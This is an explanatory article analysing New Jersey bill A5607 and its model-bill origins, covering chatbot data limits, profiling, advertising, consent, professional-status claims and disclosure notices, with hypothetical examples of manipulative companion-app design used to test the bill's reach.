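# New Jersey bill A5607: limits on manipulative chatbot design and monthly risk assessments

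## What is bill A5607, whom would it cover and where does it stand?

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 is a proposed state law that would regulate companies that build chatbots or offer them to the public. These providers could not sell users' conversations, would face limits on using them for advertising, and could use a user's personality profile only as needed to fulfill that user's request. Every month they would have to assess their chatbots for risks of harm to users, and they would have to reduce those risks under rules from the state's Attorney General. The bill would also treat chatbots as products under liability law, making it easier for injured users to sue. Each violation would carry a civil penalty of $5,000. The bill has cleared one committee in one of the Legislature's two houses and is not yet law.

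The bill's supporters argue that chatbots already do serious harm and are almost unregulated. In written testimony, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy organization in Washington, gave lawmakers a long list of harms, from financial scams and damaged reputations to unhealthy emotional attachment, violence and suicide (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026) describes A5607 as an attempt to stop "manipulative pattern matching behaviors". The official statement, a plain-language summary that the Legislature prints with the bill, refers instead to "content and data privacy requirements for chatbot providers".

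### One committee so far

Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen sponsor the bill, with Anthony Angelozzi as a co-sponsor. It entered the General Assembly, the lower house, on October 5, 2026. (Anyone looking it up should check the session. LegiPlex's *New Jersey 2024-2025 Regular Session All Bills* has a different A5607, from May 2025, which would have given employers grants and tax credits for workplaces that include neurodivergent people.)

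On October 19 the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee, which Danielsen chairs, approved the bill by five votes to one, with one abstention. Danielsen told his colleagues that the bill would protect users by "explicitly making it a product under the liability framework". Antwan McClellan, a Republican, voted no; Pizarro doesn't report why. Paul Kanitra, also a Republican, abstained after comparing people, apparently the bill's supporters, to cavemen who didn't discover fire and now want to stomp it out. Carol Murphy, a Democrat, voted yes but said she had "certain reservations", and Pizarro writes that her support holds "for now".

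All the witnesses named in press accounts spoke in favor of the bill. Beverly Brown Ruggia, representing the Consumer Federation of America and the advocacy group New Jersey Citizen Action, told the committee that manipulative chatbots affect people of all ages and that promises from technology executives are no substitute for rules. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified that the bill would limit how far providers can exploit the information people give to chatbots, and she gave equal weight to its "robust liability framework". EPIC bases its case for that framework on the industry's record, and Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* (2026) quotes its view that major chatbot companies "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits". Both witnesses came from organizations that helped write the bill's template, and Pizarro mentions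 no testimony from a chatbot company, so the coverage of the hearing mostly reflects one side.

The full Assembly has not voted on A5607. After the hearing, the bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which looks at what bills would mean for the state's finances, and it was still there when Giella wrote on November 17. The short description that accompanies Pizarro's article online says that "The Assembly passed A-5607", but the headline and the article itself correctly say that a committee did.

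To become law, A5607 would have to get through the following steps:

- The Appropriations Committee would have to advance it, either as it stands or with amendments.
- The full Assembly would have to pass it.
- The Senate would have to pass it too.
- Governor Mikie Sherrill would then sign or veto it.

The current two-year session ends in January 2028, and any bill not passed by then dies. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a further vote, an amendment or a Senate companion bill. The official statement does not include an effective date.

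### The model bill behind A5607

Most of A5607 comes from the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model bill that lawmakers in any state can adopt by filling in local details. EPIC wrote it with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The drafters were Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation, Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay, and Williams of EPIC, who later testified in New Jersey.

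EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026), the press release that launched the model bill on January 22, reports support from more than 70 organizations, including labor unions, groups of bereaved parents and an AI safety group. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) explain in their notes to lawmakers in *People-First Chatbot Bill* that they reused language from existing laws and bills where they could. Industry groups had recently challenged other technology safety laws in court, and the drafters wanted a text that would survive such a challenge.

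The first state bill based on this template came from Vermont Representative Monique Priestley. EPIC (2026) testified in March for Maryland's S.B. 827, which follows the same template. Illinois's H.B. 5044, which EPIC (2026) backed in May, uses only the liability section. Representative Valerie Foushee sponsored a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), whose text dates from July.

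The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* (2026) attributes the claim that A5607 is based on the model legislation to the bill's supporters. The official statement's wording supports that claim. It lists seven prohibitions in nearly the same order as the model legislation, and the one on using personal data to shape a chatbot's answers matches the model's text almost word for word.

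The model bill has two versions, and A5607 follows the older one, from January. Both the January text and A5607 require a monthly risk assessment. The January text also restricts "profiling", which it defines as processing data to detect and classify someone's personality and behavioral characteristics, and A5607's official statement likewise refers to "personality or behavioral characteristics". The June revision of *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) dropped the monthly schedule and replaced "profiling" with "emotional profiling", which covers a user's emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities. A smaller clue is that the June text would let users retrieve their personal data as well as their chat logs, while the January text and the New Jersey statement mention only chat logs.

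A5607 would let a provider keep a chat log for two years, unless another law required longer, compared with ten years in the January model and five in the June revision. A shorter limit leaves less chat history that a company could use to profile users or that a thief could steal. It could also leave a user who sues with less evidence, unless the user had already downloaded the logs, which the bill would allow at any time.

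The bill may also differ from the model on chat logs. The model would stop government bodies from demanding them without a wiretap warrant. The New Jersey statement lists no such rule, but it is only a summary, so the bill may still contain one.

### What counts as a chatbot, and who provides one

The official statement uses terms like "chatbot provider" and "input data" without defining them. The January model defines them all, and because A5607 follows it closely elsewhere, those definitions are the best guide to the bill's scope. However, New Jersey's sponsors may have changed some of the wording.

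In the model, a chatbot is any AI, algorithmic or automated system that generates information through text, audio, images or video "in a manner that simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation". The definition depends on how the system comes across to the user, not on its technology or purpose. A scripted program could therefore qualify alongside a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) if it imitates conversation well enough. A spreadsheet formula is automated and produces information, but it wouldn't qualify because it doesn't simulate conversation. The definition doesn't settle whether a search engine that answers questions in chatty paragraphs is a chatbot.

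A chatbot provider is "any person creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot". "Person" in a statute normally includes companies. The definition sets no minimum number of users or revenue, so a two-person startup would count as a provider, as OpenAI would.

Three more definitions concern information:

- Input data is whatever a user gives the chatbot, including text, photos, audio, video and files.
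- A chat log is broader. It takes in the input data, the chatbot's answers, and any record of either.
- Personal data is any information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person or to that person's device. It includes inferences about the person. It excludes most public information, such as government records and news reports, and it excludes data that a provider has stripped of identifying details under strict conditions.

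Under the prohibition that New Jersey copied almost word for word, a provider could use personal data from outside the user's input to shape a chatbot's answers only if the user's express request made it necessary and the user had given affirmative consent. Affirmative consent means a clear yes to a separate, specific question, so accepting the general terms of use would not count.

If a woman tells a chatbot that she has diabetes and asks for a dinner recipe, her message is input data, and the chatbot can use it freely to answer her. If the company also bought her grocery purchase history, it could not use that history in the answer unless her request required it and she had agreed. If the company's software concludes from months of chats that she is lonely, the chats are input data, but on a plain reading the conclusion is restricted personal data, because she never typed it.

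### Three test cases

The bill would clearly cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, because they converse and their makers both create them and offer them to the public. Giella names both among the products it would cover. Their inclusion alone would give the law a wide reach. In a 2025 Rutgers University study that she cites, 57 percent of New Jersey residents had used ChatGPT at least once.

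Some cases are less clear. An app store that carries the ChatGPT app is arguably "distributing" a chatbot, and nothing in the definition of a provider exempts it. A company that publishes only a model, and leaves others to build a chatbot on it, might fall outside that definition, which mentions only chatbots. The drafters define a "model" separately, as the system underlying a chatbot.

A companion app, which offers its user an ongoing friendship or romance, would also plainly qualify, since its whole product is simulated personal interaction. A5607 is unusual in that it would not need a special category for such apps. Giella contrasts it with laws in California and New York that focus on companion chatbots, where it can matter a great deal whether a product counts as a companion. Under A5607, a company would have the same basic duties whether it called a flirtatious character a companion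 or a productivity tool. An app company that rents its underlying AI from a larger developer is still a provider. Whether the developer is one too depends on whether supplying the AI amounts to "creating" or "making available" the chatbot, and the model's text can be read either way.

The hardest practical case is a shop that installs another firm's customer-service bot on its website. The software firm created the chatbot and the shop makes it available to customers, so both are providers under the model's definition. Giella reads A5607 the same way, as a bill that would cover customer service and apply to businesses that distribute chatbots or otherwise make them available.

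Many chatbot bills in other states exclude customer-service bots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* explains why this exclusion is a problem: a support bot may also answer general questions or move into broader conversation, and many of the proposals do not make clear when it stops being a customer-service tool. A5607 would avoid this problem by having no exclusion.

A small retailer would take on duties that seem written for a technology company. The official statement assigns every duty to "a chatbot provider" and does not divide the work between a vendor and its client. The retailer would have to assess the chatbot for risks each month, publish information about it and let customers download their chats, even though it might have no access to the system's inner workings. Only the data security duty expressly scales with the operation, requiring safeguards proportionate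 to the volume and nature of the data. It would help the retailer that, under the model, passing customers' chats to a vendor that processes them on the retailer's behalf does not count as selling them.

Shops would probably require vendors by contract to provide the assessment and the downloads. Nothing in the official statement indicates that such a contract would relieve the shop of responsibility if the vendor failed to provide them.

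### Which users, and where?

The committee approved the bill, but Pizarro reports that questions remained about its effectiveness, "including lack of clarity about geographic scope". He does not say who raised them.

The model bill defines a user as any natural person, regardless of age, and does not require that the person live in the state. Its definition of a provider does not mention location either. The clearest geographic limit is in the enforcement section, which lets officials seek damages and other remedies on behalf of the state's residents. If New Jersey kept those definitions, it would be unclear whether the law protects a Newark resident who chats with a companion app during a week in Ohio, or an Ohioan who does so on the Jersey Shore. It would also be unclear whether a provider in California must complete the monthly assessment as soon as one person in New Jersey opens its website.

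These situations are ordinary, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California and anyone with an internet connection can reach a chatbot from anywhere. The U.S. Constitution also limits how far a state may regulate firms outside its borders, so New Jersey has a reason to be precise. The Appropriations Committee could fix much of the problem by amending the bill, for instance to limit "user" to people who are in New Jersey when they use the chatbot.

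## Which manipulative behaviors does the bill target, and how?

The seven prohibitions in A5607's official statement are about data. They limit what a chatbot provider may process, sell or keep, and how it may treat users who refuse to let it train on their data or who download their own chats. The statement does not use the word "manipulative" or mention flattery, guilt, fake affection or any other conversational tactic, although supporters and reporters describe A5607 as a bill against manipulative chatbots. The bill would make some manipulation harder by restricting the information it relies on, but it would not restrict most manipulative talk.

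Pizarro's phrase "manipulative pattern matching" best fits the bill's limits on profiling, since a profile is a pattern that software finds in someone's behavior. It does not describe the other limits well.

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts chatbot bills by the kinds of rules they contain. It has one column for humanized or emotional systems and another for engagement optimization, or designing a product so that people use it longer. A5607's prohibitions belong in the separate columns for limits on training, advertising and data sharing. New York took a more direct approach in October by banning certain chatbot behaviors with children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

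Two other parts of A5607 could still affect how a chatbot talks. The Attorney General's rules on reducing risks might require companies to change how their chatbots converse, and companies might also make such changes to avoid injury lawsuits. Both effects would depend on decisions that officials and courts have not yet made.

The official statement is vague about two of the prohibitions, which apply only "under certain circumstances". The January model bill specifies those circumstances. Giella and EPIC confirm that A5607 covers the same subjects, including advertising, training and profiling, but its details could differ from the model bill's.

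### Personal data from outside the chat

Suppose a company runs both a social network and a chatbot, and its records show that a user has looked at her ex-husband's photos forty times this week. A chatbot with access to those records could mention him whenever she was about to log off. A5607 would prevent this in most cases, because the provider could use the records only if she asked for something that required them and affirmatively consented. Agreeing to a general offer of personalization would not be enough, since she would not have asked for anything that required the records.

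In the model, personal data excludes most public information, so a newspaper obituary for a user's wife might fall outside the rule. Information that a company creates by combining public facts with personal data still counts as personal data, which partly closes this gap and would probably cover an obituary that the company had matched to the user's account.

A larger weakness is that the rule does not restrict input data. People may tell a companion chatbot about their marriages, debts and illnesses, and without asking them, the provider could use all of it to shape the next answer.

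### Advertisements

Under the model, a provider may not use a chat log to decide whether to show a user an ad, to choose what to advertise, or to tailor the ad or its presentation. The official statement mentions only "certain circumstances regarding advertisements". New Jersey's version is probably similar, because the drafters kept their wording in June and the federal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives begins its advertising rule the same way.

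The model has no exception for consent here, so even users who wanted relevant ads could not agree to them. The rule also covers the current conversation, because a chat log includes whatever the user has just typed. Showing an airline ad to someone who asks about flights to Lisbon would be a violation, although search engines routinely do much the same.

This rule would make it harder to exploit people at weak moments, such as when a diet company pays to reach someone who has told a chatbot that she hates her body. Winters and colleagues write that Meta has already started using chats to target ads. Their definition of an advertisement includes spoken statements, so it would also cover a companion character that recommends a whiskey because the distiller paid it to.

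Plenty of advertising would remain legal. A provider could show everyone the same ad and still earn more if people stayed longer and saw more ads. It could also choose a banner beside the chat based on the user's browsing history, since the rule covers only chat logs.

A provider could also promote its own products. In the model, a promotion is an advertisement only if the brand gives the provider money or something else of value to display it. When a companion app promotes its own premium subscription, no other company is paying, so the advertising rule apparently does not apply.

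### Profiling

The limits on profiling target companies that work out a person's weak points and then use them. In the model, a provider may profile a user only as far as necessary to fulfill that user's express request, and may use the resulting labels only for that request.

If a user asks which careers would suit her temperament, the provider could analyze her chats, classify her as cautious and eager to please, and use that label to suggest careers. But it could not then use the label to choose the sales pitch she was least likely to refuse.

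The official statement repeats the limit on using labels almost word for word. The limit on creating labels presumably falls under the statement's vaguer ban on processing chat logs or personal data "under certain circumstances". EPIC lists limits on "extensive harmful profiling" among the bill's protections.

An express request would loosen these limits, but consent alone would not. The model does not define "express request." A user who types "get to know me" has arguably asked for a profile, but the provider could use it only as far as her request required, so it could not use the profile to sell her something.

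It is unclear whether the limits would cover emotions, because A5607 follows the January definition of profiling, which is about personality and behavior. Shyness is a personality trait, and chatting until 3 a.m. every night is a behavior, but a company could argue that loneliness or grief is neither. Winters and colleagues switched to "emotional profiling" in June, which rules out that argument.

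A chatbot may not need a profile to tailor its replies to a user's emotions, because a large language model generates each reply from the text of the conversation. If a user writes that nobody called on his birthday, the model can produce a reply suited to a lonely person without any software labeling him "lonely". A court would have to decide whether the system had "detected and classified" him or had only answered his message.

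The model also exempts the processing of chat logs for user safety, so a provider could scan conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. This exemption is sensible, but read literally it creates a loophole. If a safety team labeled someone "vulnerable", the limit on using profiling labels would not stop the marketing team from using that label, because it would not come from profiling. The rule on outside personal data would provide some protection, since the label is an inference the user never typed and the chatbot could not use it to shape answers without a request and consent.

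### Sale, storage and retaliation

The ban on selling chat logs would keep what people confide in a chatbot away from buyers who might exploit it, such as a lender looking for desperate borrowers. The New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 2023, Chapter 266* (2024), the state's general privacy law, already lets people opt out of the sale of their personal data. A5607 would ban the sale of chat logs even if the user had not opted out.

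In the model, a sale includes any exchange for money or other valuable consideration, as well as letting a third party use the data. With affirmative consent, a user could still tell a chatbot to share information, for instance by asking it to book a table and give the restaurant his name. The ban applies only to chat logs, so a provider that sold the label "lonely" without the underlying conversation would not clearly violate it, though it would probably violate the limit on using profiling labels.

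The two-year limit on keeping chat logs would do less against manipulation. It would stop a chatbot from bringing up something a user wrote five years earlier, but a few weeks of nightly conversation can reveal a lot about the user. The limit also does not expressly cover conclusions drawn from the chats, so a provider might keep the label "lonely" for a user after deleting the messages it was based on.

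The official statement has no exception for users who want a chatbot to remember more. Someone who wanted a companion to recall their first conversations three years later would have to download them before the deadline and paste them back in.

The model bars companies from pressuring users through retaliation. A company may not refuse service, charge more or offer a worse product because a user declined to let it train on their data or accessed their own chat logs. A discount for users who agree to training would presumably violate this rule, since those who refused would pay more.

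The ban does not protect a user who refuses to share outside data, such as her purchase history, so a provider might be able to withhold a feature from her. If it threatened to withhold the whole product, she could argue that any consent given under that threat did not meet the model's requirement that consent be "freely given".

### Training and children's data

Companies can use conversations to teach a model which replies keep people talking. Under the January text, a provider would need affirmative consent to train on an adult's data and could not train on a minor's data at all, even with a parent's permission. (The ban covers users under 18 and the consent rule covers those "over 18", which leaves some doubt about 18-year-olds.)

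The bill defines training as using input data to adjust or modify a model. The definition excludes testing for risks of harm and making changes to address those risks, so a provider could use chats to make its chatbot safer without asking permission.

The definition appears to exclude other ways of optimizing a chatbot for engagement. A provider could release two versions, measure which one people used longer, and give that one to everybody, without adjusting a model on anything that users typed.

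Giella reports that A5607 would restrict the use of children's personal data. The rule could be as strict as the one in the model bill, which would require a parent's affirmative consent before a provider processes the chat log or personal data of a user it knows or should know is below a certain age. Each state can set that age at 13 or 18. The official statement does not include New Jersey's choice.

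The choice of age matters because "processing" includes any use, storage or analysis of data. A chatbot must process a message to answer it, so the rule would in effect require a parent's permission before a child could use a chatbot. If New Jersey chose 18, a 17-year-old would need permission to ask ChatGPT about chemistry. For the children it covered, this rule could do more to prevent manipulation than any of the data limits for adults, but it would also restrict a lot of harmless use.

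The model does not expressly require providers to check ages. Whether a provider "should know" that a user is a child depends on objective circumstances. For example, a user who mentions her eighth-grade homework strongly suggests that she is a child.

### What counts as consent?

Under the model, a clear yes to a specific question is not enough for affirmative consent. The yes must also be freely given, informed and unambiguous, and the provider's consent screen would have to meet these conditions:

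- The request stands alone and is easy to notice.
- It describes the practice in easy-to-understand language.
- People with disabilities can reasonably find and use it.
- It is available in every language in which the provider offers the chatbot.
- The option to refuse is at least as prominent as the option to agree, and refusing takes no more steps than agreeing.

A provider could not treat silence or continued use of the chatbot as consent. Closing a pop-up or hovering over it would not count either. A false or materially misleading statement would invalidate consent.

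A compliant screen might display the question "May we use your conversations to train our AI?", explain in two sentences what that involves, and offer "Yes" and "No" buttons of the same size. A screen with a bright "Continue" button and a small gray link to "Manage options" would fail because the option to refuse would be harder to see and take longer to use. Consent must be specific, so a provider should not use one button for both training and access to purchase history. The model does not expressly let a user withdraw consent later.

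Agreement also doesn't count if the provider obtained it through a dark pattern. The bill defines a dark pattern as a user interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, and includes any practice that the Federal Trade Commission calls a dark pattern. Because the definition depends on an interface's effect, a company probably could not defend a confusing screen by showing that the confusion was unintended.

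This is the closest the model's legal text comes to banning manipulation, but it is narrow, because dark patterns matter there only because they invalidate consent. A company that hid the button for closing its app would be using a dark pattern but would not violate the consent rules, since it would not be asking for consent.

The definition is harder to apply when a chatbot asks for consent in conversation. For example, a companion character might say, "I'd feel so much closer to you if you let me remember everything," just before the app displays a flawless consent screen. The model does not settle whether this plea counts as part of the user interface, or as a materially misleading statement about the character's feelings. If it counted as either, the user's agreement would be invalid.

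### A lonely user and a companion app

Suppose a divorced man of 45 in Trenton talks to a companion app every night. The app infers that he is lonely, stores that conclusion, and uses it to prolong his chats and sell him a subscription. The table shows how A5607's rules would apply together to the app's behavior if the bill kept the January model's wording.

| What the app does | What the bill would do | Reason |
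|---|---|---|
| Replies warmly when he writes that he eats dinner alone | Allow it | The provider may use input data to answer him |
| Brings up his lonely dinners a week later | Allow it, within the two-year limit | His own messages are still input data |
| Labels him "lonely" | Bar it unless his express request makes it necessary | This is profiling, if loneliness counts as a personality or behavioral characteristic |
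| Uses the label to shape the chatbot's replies | Bar it unless his request makes it necessary and he gives affirmative consent | The label is personal data that he did not type |
| Uses the label to message him when he is least likely to resist | Bar it | None of his requests makes this necessary |
| Sends "I miss you" to every user at 11 p.m. | Allow it | The message uses no profile |
| Shows him a dating site's paid ad because of his chats | Bar it, even with his consent | The advertising rule has no exception for consent |
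| Trains a model on his chats to find out which replies keep people talking | Allow it only with affirmative consent | He is an adult |
| Uses the label to time a subscription offer | Bar it | None of his requests makes this necessary |
| Makes the same subscription offer to every user | Allow it | The offer uses no profile, and no other company pays for it |
| Flatters him, or answers "good night" with "Please don't leave me alone" | Allow it | None of the prohibitions covers conversational tactics |

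Some of these answers could be less certain if the user had typed, "I'm lonely, please be my friend," because the provider could claim that it needed the label to fulfill his request. If he had also given affirmative consent, that would be a plausible defense of friendlier replies, but a poor one for a well-timed subscription offer. Enforcing this distinction would require finding out how the provider had used the label, and most of the evidence would be on the provider's servers.

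The app's owner could also avoid most of the limits by redesigning the product. It could delete the label and feed the man's earlier messages back into the language model, which could still produce replies suited to a lonely man. It could also program the character to plead with every user who says good night. The app's sales system would no longer be built around his particular weaknesses, but his evenings with the app might feel much the same.

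### Why regulate data instead of speech?

Press accounts of the committee hearing quote no sponsor arguing for limits on data over limits on speech. Danielsen talked about product liability. The case for data limits comes mainly from the model's drafters. Winters and colleagues write that restricting personal data would "significantly reduce the ability for chatbots to employ dangerous and manipulative companion-like features", presumably because a companion's hold on someone depends partly on how much it knows about them. EPIC also lists "manipulation and deception" among the documented harms of chatbots, so the drafters intend these limits to do more than protect privacy.

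Limits on data are easier to define than bans on manipulative behavior. The sale of a chat log is fairly easy to define, but a ban on flattery would have to distinguish it from encouragement, and a ban on inducing guilt would still have to let a chatbot tell a user that he had been cruel to his sister. Data limits also avoid having the government decide what a chatbot may say to an adult, which would raise harder free-speech questions.

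But these limits work best against manipulation tailored to one person. A chatbot's plea not to leave can work on many people without any information about them. Where personal details do help, the most useful may be those the user typed, and the bill would let the provider use them in its replies.

Violations would also be hard to detect. A user cannot see a label in a company's database or tell that it determined when he got a notification, whereas he can screenshot a chatbot message begging him to stay. Downloading his chat logs would probably not give him the company's conclusions about him, which only the broader access right in the June text seems to cover.

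The June revision seems intended to do more than limit data use. It would require providers to disable certain design features for users they know or should know are under 18. The rule covers any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence, compulsive use, death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency. A character that begs children to stay could violate the rule without using any personal data.

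That rule would not protect the man in Trenton because he is an adult, and A5607's official statement includes no similar rule. To stop the app from pleading with him under A5607, New Jersey would have to rely on the Attorney General's rules or the threat of an injury lawsuit.

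## How could chatbots be presented to users?

According to Giella, A5607 would also stop providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice. The official statement doesn't mention this rule, but it says the bill sets "content" requirements as well as privacy ones, and "content" may refer to this rule. The model bill has such a rule, and Winters and colleagues left its wording unchanged in June.

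### Claims of professional status

The model legislation would bar providers from using "any term, letter, or phrase" that implies a licensed professional supplied or endorsed a chatbot's output, or that the output is equivalent to a professional's. It lists licensed healthcare, legal and accounting professionals, along with certified financial planners and fiduciaries. Each state would add the other professions it licenses, which in New Jersey could include engineers and architects.

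The rule covers any term, letter or phrase in the chatbot's advertising, interface or outputs. A company could not let its chatbot introduce itself as a doctor, even if its advertising was accurate. The word "letter" seems to refer to initials such as "M.D." or "R.N." The rule may not cover pictures, such as a cartoon character in a white coat.

The rule's wording does not mention intent, so a provider could break it without meaning to mislead anyone. It does not mention disclaimers either. A court might decide that "not a substitute for medical advice" in small print cancels the implication of a bold "Dr." above it, but nothing in the model requires that result.

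The rule restricts claims about a chatbot's advice, but not the advice itself. New York's SB 7263 would go further by making companies liable for some chatbot advice, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, is closer to New Jersey's rule but covers only health care. It bars developers and deployers from implying that a licensed health professional provides an AI system's output, according to *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

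### Four sample wordings

A company that sells an "AI therapist" would probably violate the model's rule. The name suggests that the product does a therapist's job, and the rule bars claims of equivalence even if "AI" makes clear that no human therapist is typing. The company could better argue that "therapist" alone does not name a particular license. "AI wellness coach" would be safer, because coaches generally do not need a license.

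The slogan "Reviewed by doctors" can mislead users even when it is true. If three physicians checked 200 sample answers before an app's launch, users could easily think that doctors endorse whatever the chatbot tells them, including answers no doctor has seen. The company could instead describe exactly what the physicians did, although a cautious lawyer might still worry about the implication. The model has no exception for accurate claims, so read literally, it would bar a hospital from telling patients that a nurse had approved a chatbot's answer, even if a nurse had read and approved that very answer.

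Role-play is harder to judge. If a user is writing a hospital drama and asks the chatbot to play a nurse, a line like "Hand me the gauze" does not imply that a real nurse is providing the output. The implication is much stronger if the same character tells the user that she has been a nurse for twelve years and that his chest pain is only heartburn. The model has no exception for fiction, so a court would have to distinguish these cases by context. The provider could argue that the user invented the nurse, but that defense is weak because the rule expressly covers outputs and the chatbot produced the claim about her experience.

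The bill would allow accurate medical information with no claim of a license. A chatbot could explain that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, or list the usual symptoms of appendicitis. Inaccurate information would not break this rule either, though a user injured by it might sue under the bill's liability section. The provider would have to be careful in advertising the chatbot's accuracy. The claim "Beats doctors on medical exams" might accurately report a test result, but it arguably implies that the chatbot's answers are at least equivalent to a doctor's.

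### Promises of confidentiality

The model's rule on professional claims also covers "any representation that a user's input data or chat log is confidential". Doctors and lawyers have legal duties to keep what they hear secret, so someone who confesses to an "AI lawyer" may assume that the law protects that conversation too, which it normally does not.

Such promises can also encourage people to reveal more. A companion character that says "Your secrets are safe with me" would probably break the rule, because the rule covers what a chatbot says.

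The model is less clear about whether it bans every claim of confidentiality or only claims that suggest a professional relationship. The sentence about confidentiality is part of the rule on professionals, which supports the narrower reading, but the word "any" supports the broader one. Under the broader reading, a law firm that gave its clients a chatbot could not tell them their chats were confidential, even if it had a duty to protect them. A provider could avoid the question by describing its practices instead, for example by writing that it encrypts chats and does not sell them.

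### Other bills on professional claims

New Jersey lawmakers have proposed narrower versions of this rule. A799 would bar anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state from advertising or representing to the public that it can act as a licensed mental health professional. The bill is clearly aimed at chatbots marketed as an "AI therapist" and would not cover one that claimed to be a tax accountant. BillTrack50's *NJ A799* (2026) puts the maximum penalty under the state's Consumer Fraud Act at $10,000 for a first offense and $20,000 for later ones.

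A799 went to the Assembly Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on January 13, 2026, and was still there in March. An earlier version, described in BillTrack50's *NJ A5603* (2025), went to the same committee in May 2025 and did not become law before that session ended.

Senate bill S4088, introduced on May 4, 2026, would cover every profession that New Jersey licenses. It would bar companies that market generative AI to the public from suggesting in advertising or public statements that the AI can practice such a profession, according to Brach Eichler's *Can AI Be Your Lawyer?* (2026). Unlike the model, the bill does not expressly cover what a chatbot writes in a private conversation, so it might not apply to the role-playing nurse.

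### A notice that the chatbot is not human

The model would also require providers to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot and not a person. The notice would have to appear before the chatbot produces any output, every hour after that, and each time the user asks whether it is a real person.

The notice must be in the language of the conversation and accessible to users with disabilities. Its text must be easy for an average user to read and at least as large as any other text on the interface. For a shop with a small chat window on its website, the required size depends on whether "interface" means the window or the whole page, where the largest text may be a sale banner. The Attorney General would write further rules on the notice's form and content and supply a template.

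Those rules would need a separate standard for voice chatbots, because a type size can't apply to speech. They would also have to define how to count the hours when someone closes an app and returns the next morning, which the model doesn't specify. A provider could restart the clock with each visit, but the text doesn't clearly require it.

The duty to answer truthfully when users ask whether a chatbot is human would interrupt role-play. If a user asks a companion character, "Are you real?", the provider would have to show the notice even if the user would rather stay in the story. Indirect questions are harder to judge, because a user who asks the character where she grew up may be playing along or may have started to wonder whether she is real.

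### Does A5607 include the notice?

It is unconfirmed whether A5607 requires chatbot providers to tell users that a chatbot isn't human. The official statement lists five duties for them, but this isn't one of them. Giella doesn't mention it either.

The bill may include the notice anyway. A5607 closely follows the January model, in which the notice comes directly after the rule on professional advice. The official statement omits that rule too, even though Giella reports that it is in the bill. However, EPIC mentioned regular reminders when it described Maryland's version of the model, while its description of A5607 emphasizes privacy and liability. The New Jersey sponsors may have left the notice out because other bills already deal with it. One sponsor, Marisa Sweeney, also sponsors a separate bill on notices for AI companions.

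### New Jersey's existing law and pending notice bills

New Jersey already requires people to disclose their use of bots in some cases. Under a law from the New Jersey Legislature (2019), anyone who uses an online bot to communicate with a person in the state must clearly disclose the bot at the start if the communication is connected with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, or if it seeks support for a candidate, a party or a ballot question. The law took effect in July 2020, and the maximum penalty rises from $2,500 for a first offense to $10,000 for a third, according to *New Jersey*, a list of AI laws from the law firm Orrick.

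New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Definitions relative to use of bots* (2023) defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts or actions never, or almost never, come directly from a live person. This definition fits a fake social media account better than it fits ChatGPT, but it could also cover a shop's sales chatbot. The law would not help most users of companion apps, because a conversation about a bad day at work has no connection with a sale. If the character started recommending a paid subscription, the law might apply to that part of the conversation. One disclosure at the start would be enough, however long the user stayed.

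Sweeney's bill, *Assembly, No. 4732* (New Jersey Legislature, 2026), would fill part of this gap by requiring the operator of an AI companion to notify users, at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice could be spoken or written. Each violation would cost $15,000, three times the civil penalty in A5607.

Suppose the man in Trenton opens his companion app at 9 p.m. and talks until 12:30. Under A4732 he would get notices at 9 and midnight. Under the model he would get them at 9, 10, 11 and midnight, plus one whenever he asked whether the character was real. An operator that followed the model's schedule would also comply with A4732's schedule.

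However, A4732 covers fewer products. A system counts as an AI companion only if it is designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier interactions or preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A company might avoid the law just by removing the unprompted questions. Unlike the model, the bill also protects only people who use a companion "within the State".

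A third measure, A4730, would cover businesses that use generative AI to deal with consumers. *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), by the law firm O'Toole Scrivo, describes it as potentially the most consequential of five AI bills introduced together in March. A business would need to give notice at the start if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were dealing with a human. A support chatbot called "Jenna" that types with pauses would need a notice, while one called "ShopBot" might not. The model would require notices from both. Another bill in the group, A4729, would require generative AI chatbots to identify themselves before giving voters election information.

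All five bills cleared their first committee in March, according to Trapani's *NJ Assembly committee advances package of AI protection bills* (2026). A4732 then went to the Assembly Children, Families and Food Security Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed no amendment or further action as of mid-June. A4730 went to the Consumer Affairs Committee, according to Legilist's *A 4730* (2026). Orrick's list for October 2026 includes no law that requires notices from AI companions or prohibits advertising AI as a licensed professional.

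### Would reminders change anything?

Someone who thinks a chatbot called "Jenna" is a person may be more patient with it, or trust it more, than if they knew it was software. One clear notice at the start should correct most of this misunderstanding, and a fourth seems unlikely to add much.

Companion apps are different because many of their users already know that they are talking to software. Winters and colleagues seem to recognize this in the June model, whose definition of emotional dependence does not require a user to believe that the chatbot is human. The signs they list include distress at the prospect of losing access to the chatbot and statements that it is the user's main source of emotional support, both of which can appear in users who know it is software.

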